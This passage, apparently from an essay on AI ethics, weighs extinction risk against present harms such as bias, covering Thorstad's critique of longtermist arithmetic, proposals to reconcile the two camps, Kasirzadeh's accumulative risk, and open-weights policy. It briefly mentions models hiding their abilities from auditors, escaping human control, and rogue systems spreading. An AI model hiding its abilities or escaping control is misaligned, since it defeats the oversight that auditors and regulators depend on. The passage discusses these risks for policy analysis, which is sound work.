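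David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, objects to the opposite change, counting everyone who might ever live, as longtermists do. *Three Mistakes in "Three Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk"*, a reply to one of his papers, cites an estimate of 10^52 future people. With that many people, reducing the risk by even one in a trillion trillion is worth 10^28 expected lives, so a tiny probability again outweighs everything else, as in Pascal's mugging.

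Thorstad argues that such calculations leave out factors such as population dynamics and the risk that remains in later centuries. In Bio(un)ethical's *David Thorstad*, a podcast interview, he discusses the first of these: people may not choose to have enough children to fill the future. To see the effect of later risk, suppose every century carries the same chance r of extinction, and each century that humanity survives is worth v. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r, which is four centuries' worth at a risk of 20% a century. Removing all of this century's risk but none of the later risk would raise the value to v/r, or five centuries' worth, and the gain would be one century's worth at any r.

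So someone who thinks extinction is likely now and will stay likely has less reason to expect an astronomical payoff from preventing it this century. Longtermists usually reply that the present is unusually dangerous, and that the risk will fall to almost nothing once humanity has learned to handle its technology. If they are right, the payoff could be enormous, but there is little evidence for their further prediction. The worked example avoids the dispute because it counts only people alive today.

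Thorstad also objects to talk of existential risk itself. In a 2024 post summarised by Swoboda and colleagues, he says that it helps politicians divert attention from their failure to deal with existing problems. He also says, as *Nature*'s editors do, that it feeds an AI arms race between countries. If these harms are real, a full calculation would have to include them.

### Attempts to dissolve the choice

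Five years before its pause letter, the Future of Life Institute (2018) argued that work on extinction risk and work on present harms compete little for funding or talent, because they attract different people. It said that someone who cares about social justice is more likely to study biased algorithms, while someone who cares about the far future is more likely to study superintelligence. It conceded that the two subjects compete for media attention, but suggested that this conflict could in theory disappear if current concerns got essentially all the coverage.

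Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, instead call the division between the two sets of concerns a mistake because they are connected. Policies and collaborations set up now for privacy or bias could shape how governments deal with far more capable systems later, and people working on immediate problems could use the other group's long-range forecasting. Price quotes their remark that technology can show "strong path dependence", meaning that decisions made now may limit later ones. Releasing a model openly is an extreme case of this.

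Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, proposes replacing the division between near-term and long-term concerns with one between people who develop AI for its intellectual interest and people who want it to benefit society, whether now or later. That might unite Gebru and Bengio on some questions. It would do less to settle the dispute over releasing model weights, because both sides say they are trying to benefit society.

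A more practical proposal comes from Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, who want AI researchers to borrow the methods that companies use to manage risk. A company that makes chemicals has to prevent spills this year and also plan for the day when its whole business becomes untenable, and competent managers do both. Sætra and Danaher put AI's dangers on a grid of likelihood against impact. They tentatively place extinction at low likelihood and very high impact, and bias at very high likelihood and lower impact. Managers can then respond to each danger in one of four ways:

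- **Tolerate** it, for example by acknowledging a warning about extinction and carrying on for now.
- **Treat** it, by changing the system to reduce the danger.
- **Transfer** it, which makes it somebody else's problem.
- **Terminate** the activity that causes it, as the pause letter asked for a time.

Sætra and Danaher remark that transferring a risk is useful to corporations but not to society as a whole. A developer comes close to transferring the risk when it publishes a dangerous model under a licence forbidding misuse and leaves enforcement to the police.

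The grid would help people see what they disagree about, though it can't resolve the disagreement. A single box marked "low likelihood" could include both a one-in-a-thousand risk and a one-in-ten-million risk, and in the worked example the first justifies withholding the model and the second doesn't. Sætra and Danaher also expect some critics to refuse to fill in the grid. Emily Bender has said that people worried about extinction are "not natural allies" of those concerned with present harms, and some critics see the choice of which risks to measure as an exercise of power.

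For such cases, Stix and Maas (2021) suggest an "incompletely theorized agreement" in *Bridging the gap*. In this concept from law, people agree on what to do while disagreeing about why, much as judges can agree on a verdict for different reasons. Sætra and Danaher suggest that the camps could cooperate on audits of algorithms and bans on military uses of AI, for example. This approach doesn't require the two sides to agree on the risk of extinction, but it works only where their reasons lead to the same policy.

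Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct another way to avoid the choice. The argument is that every AI disaster depends on some human failing, such as carelessness, malice or bad regulation. People have reason to correct those failings anyway, so work on takeover scenarios would need little separate funding. Swoboda and colleagues reply that somebody has to study the scenarios to learn which failings matter most, and that calling every mistake a human failing makes the claim true but useless.

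### Collapse by accumulation

The proposals so far treat extinction and present harms as separate dangers. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that the second can grow into the first. Most writers on existential risk have in mind what she calls decisive risk, in which a superintelligent AI causes an abrupt disaster. In accumulative risk, smaller disruptions weaken society over years until a shock it could once have absorbed causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to climate change, in which individually minor emissions add up to a major effect.

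To illustrate, she imagines a world in 2040 where deepfakes have made public debate nearly impossible, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust any source of news riot, and governments too busy with problems at home to cooperate drift into wars. None of these problems alone would have ended civilisation.

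Kasirzadeh considers the objection that humanity has survived the collapse of civilisations before. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, as COVID-19 showed when it disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread around the world, but economies then recovered, so it isn't evidence that a collapse would be permanent. She sees no inherent reason to think accumulative risk less plausible than decisive risk, and calls for simulations to test the idea. There is little evidence for either so far, and Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about missing cases and theories applies to both.

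If she is right, bias and disinformation matter both because they hurt people now and because they contribute to a later collapse. Under Price's rule, they would then deserve attention on the same grounds as a takeover. That removes one reason for ranking extinction above present harms, but it also makes the rule less useful to a funder, since almost any harm could be said to contribute slightly to the end of civilisation.

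Accumulative risk doesn't clearly favour open or closed models either. Her 2040 scenario includes small laboratories using widely available AI to make deadlier pathogens, and a handful of companies that control AI and have driven inequality to record levels. Closing models would probably reduce the first problem and might worsen the second.

Kasirzadeh recommends different institutions for the two kinds of risk, running at the same time. For decisive risk, she wants central control modeled on nuclear non-proliferation, with international monitoring and strict rules for developing advanced AI. For accumulative risk, she wants many bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, as financial regulators do to spot dangers to the whole banking system.

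### Policies that serve both, and the choice that remains

Some measures would be worth having whether the chance of extinction is 1% or zero. An independent auditor who can examine a model's internal workings could look for racial bias and for signs that the model hides its abilities. Fixing software flaws faster would hinder fraudsters today and make it harder for a rogue system to spread. Laws requiring companies to report serious incidents would help with both present harms and catastrophic risk, provided that "incident" covered discrimination as well as models escaping human control.

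An article on AI regulation in Lawfare goes further and calls the two kinds of risk mostly complementary. It argues for oversight at every stage, from a model's design and training to its deployment and any later fine-tuning, and says that many steps against present harms are first steps towards regulating more advanced systems. Open weights are a problem at the last stage, because nobody can oversee the fine-tuning of a downloaded model on a private machine, whereas the developer of a closed model can monitor its customers' fine-tuning and report it to a regulator. A legislator who wants complete oversight to address both kinds of risk therefore has to give up some openness, including the openness that helps outsiders find bias.

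Shared policies also need staff and money. Price admits that people with finite resources have to choose, though he thinks this is a reason to plan for both dangers together. A regulator that can hire ten specialists must decide how many will know about viruses and how many about employment law. AlgorithmWatch complains in *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) that superintelligence gets outsized attention when highly capable models already need urgent governance. Both camps could accept testing those models before release and still disagree about what to test first.

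Publishing the weights of most models involves little trade-off. A model that can't help much with a weapon adds almost nothing to the risk of catastrophe, so even a modest benefit to researchers or small companies is enough reason to publish its weights. The choice is harder when a model has a dangerous ability and employers, banks and hospitals also use it. Its developer could give auditors access and publish the weights years later, once defences had caught up. That would be enough for a historian studying bias, but it would do little for an applicant whom the model rejected this week and who wants someone other than the developer to find out why.
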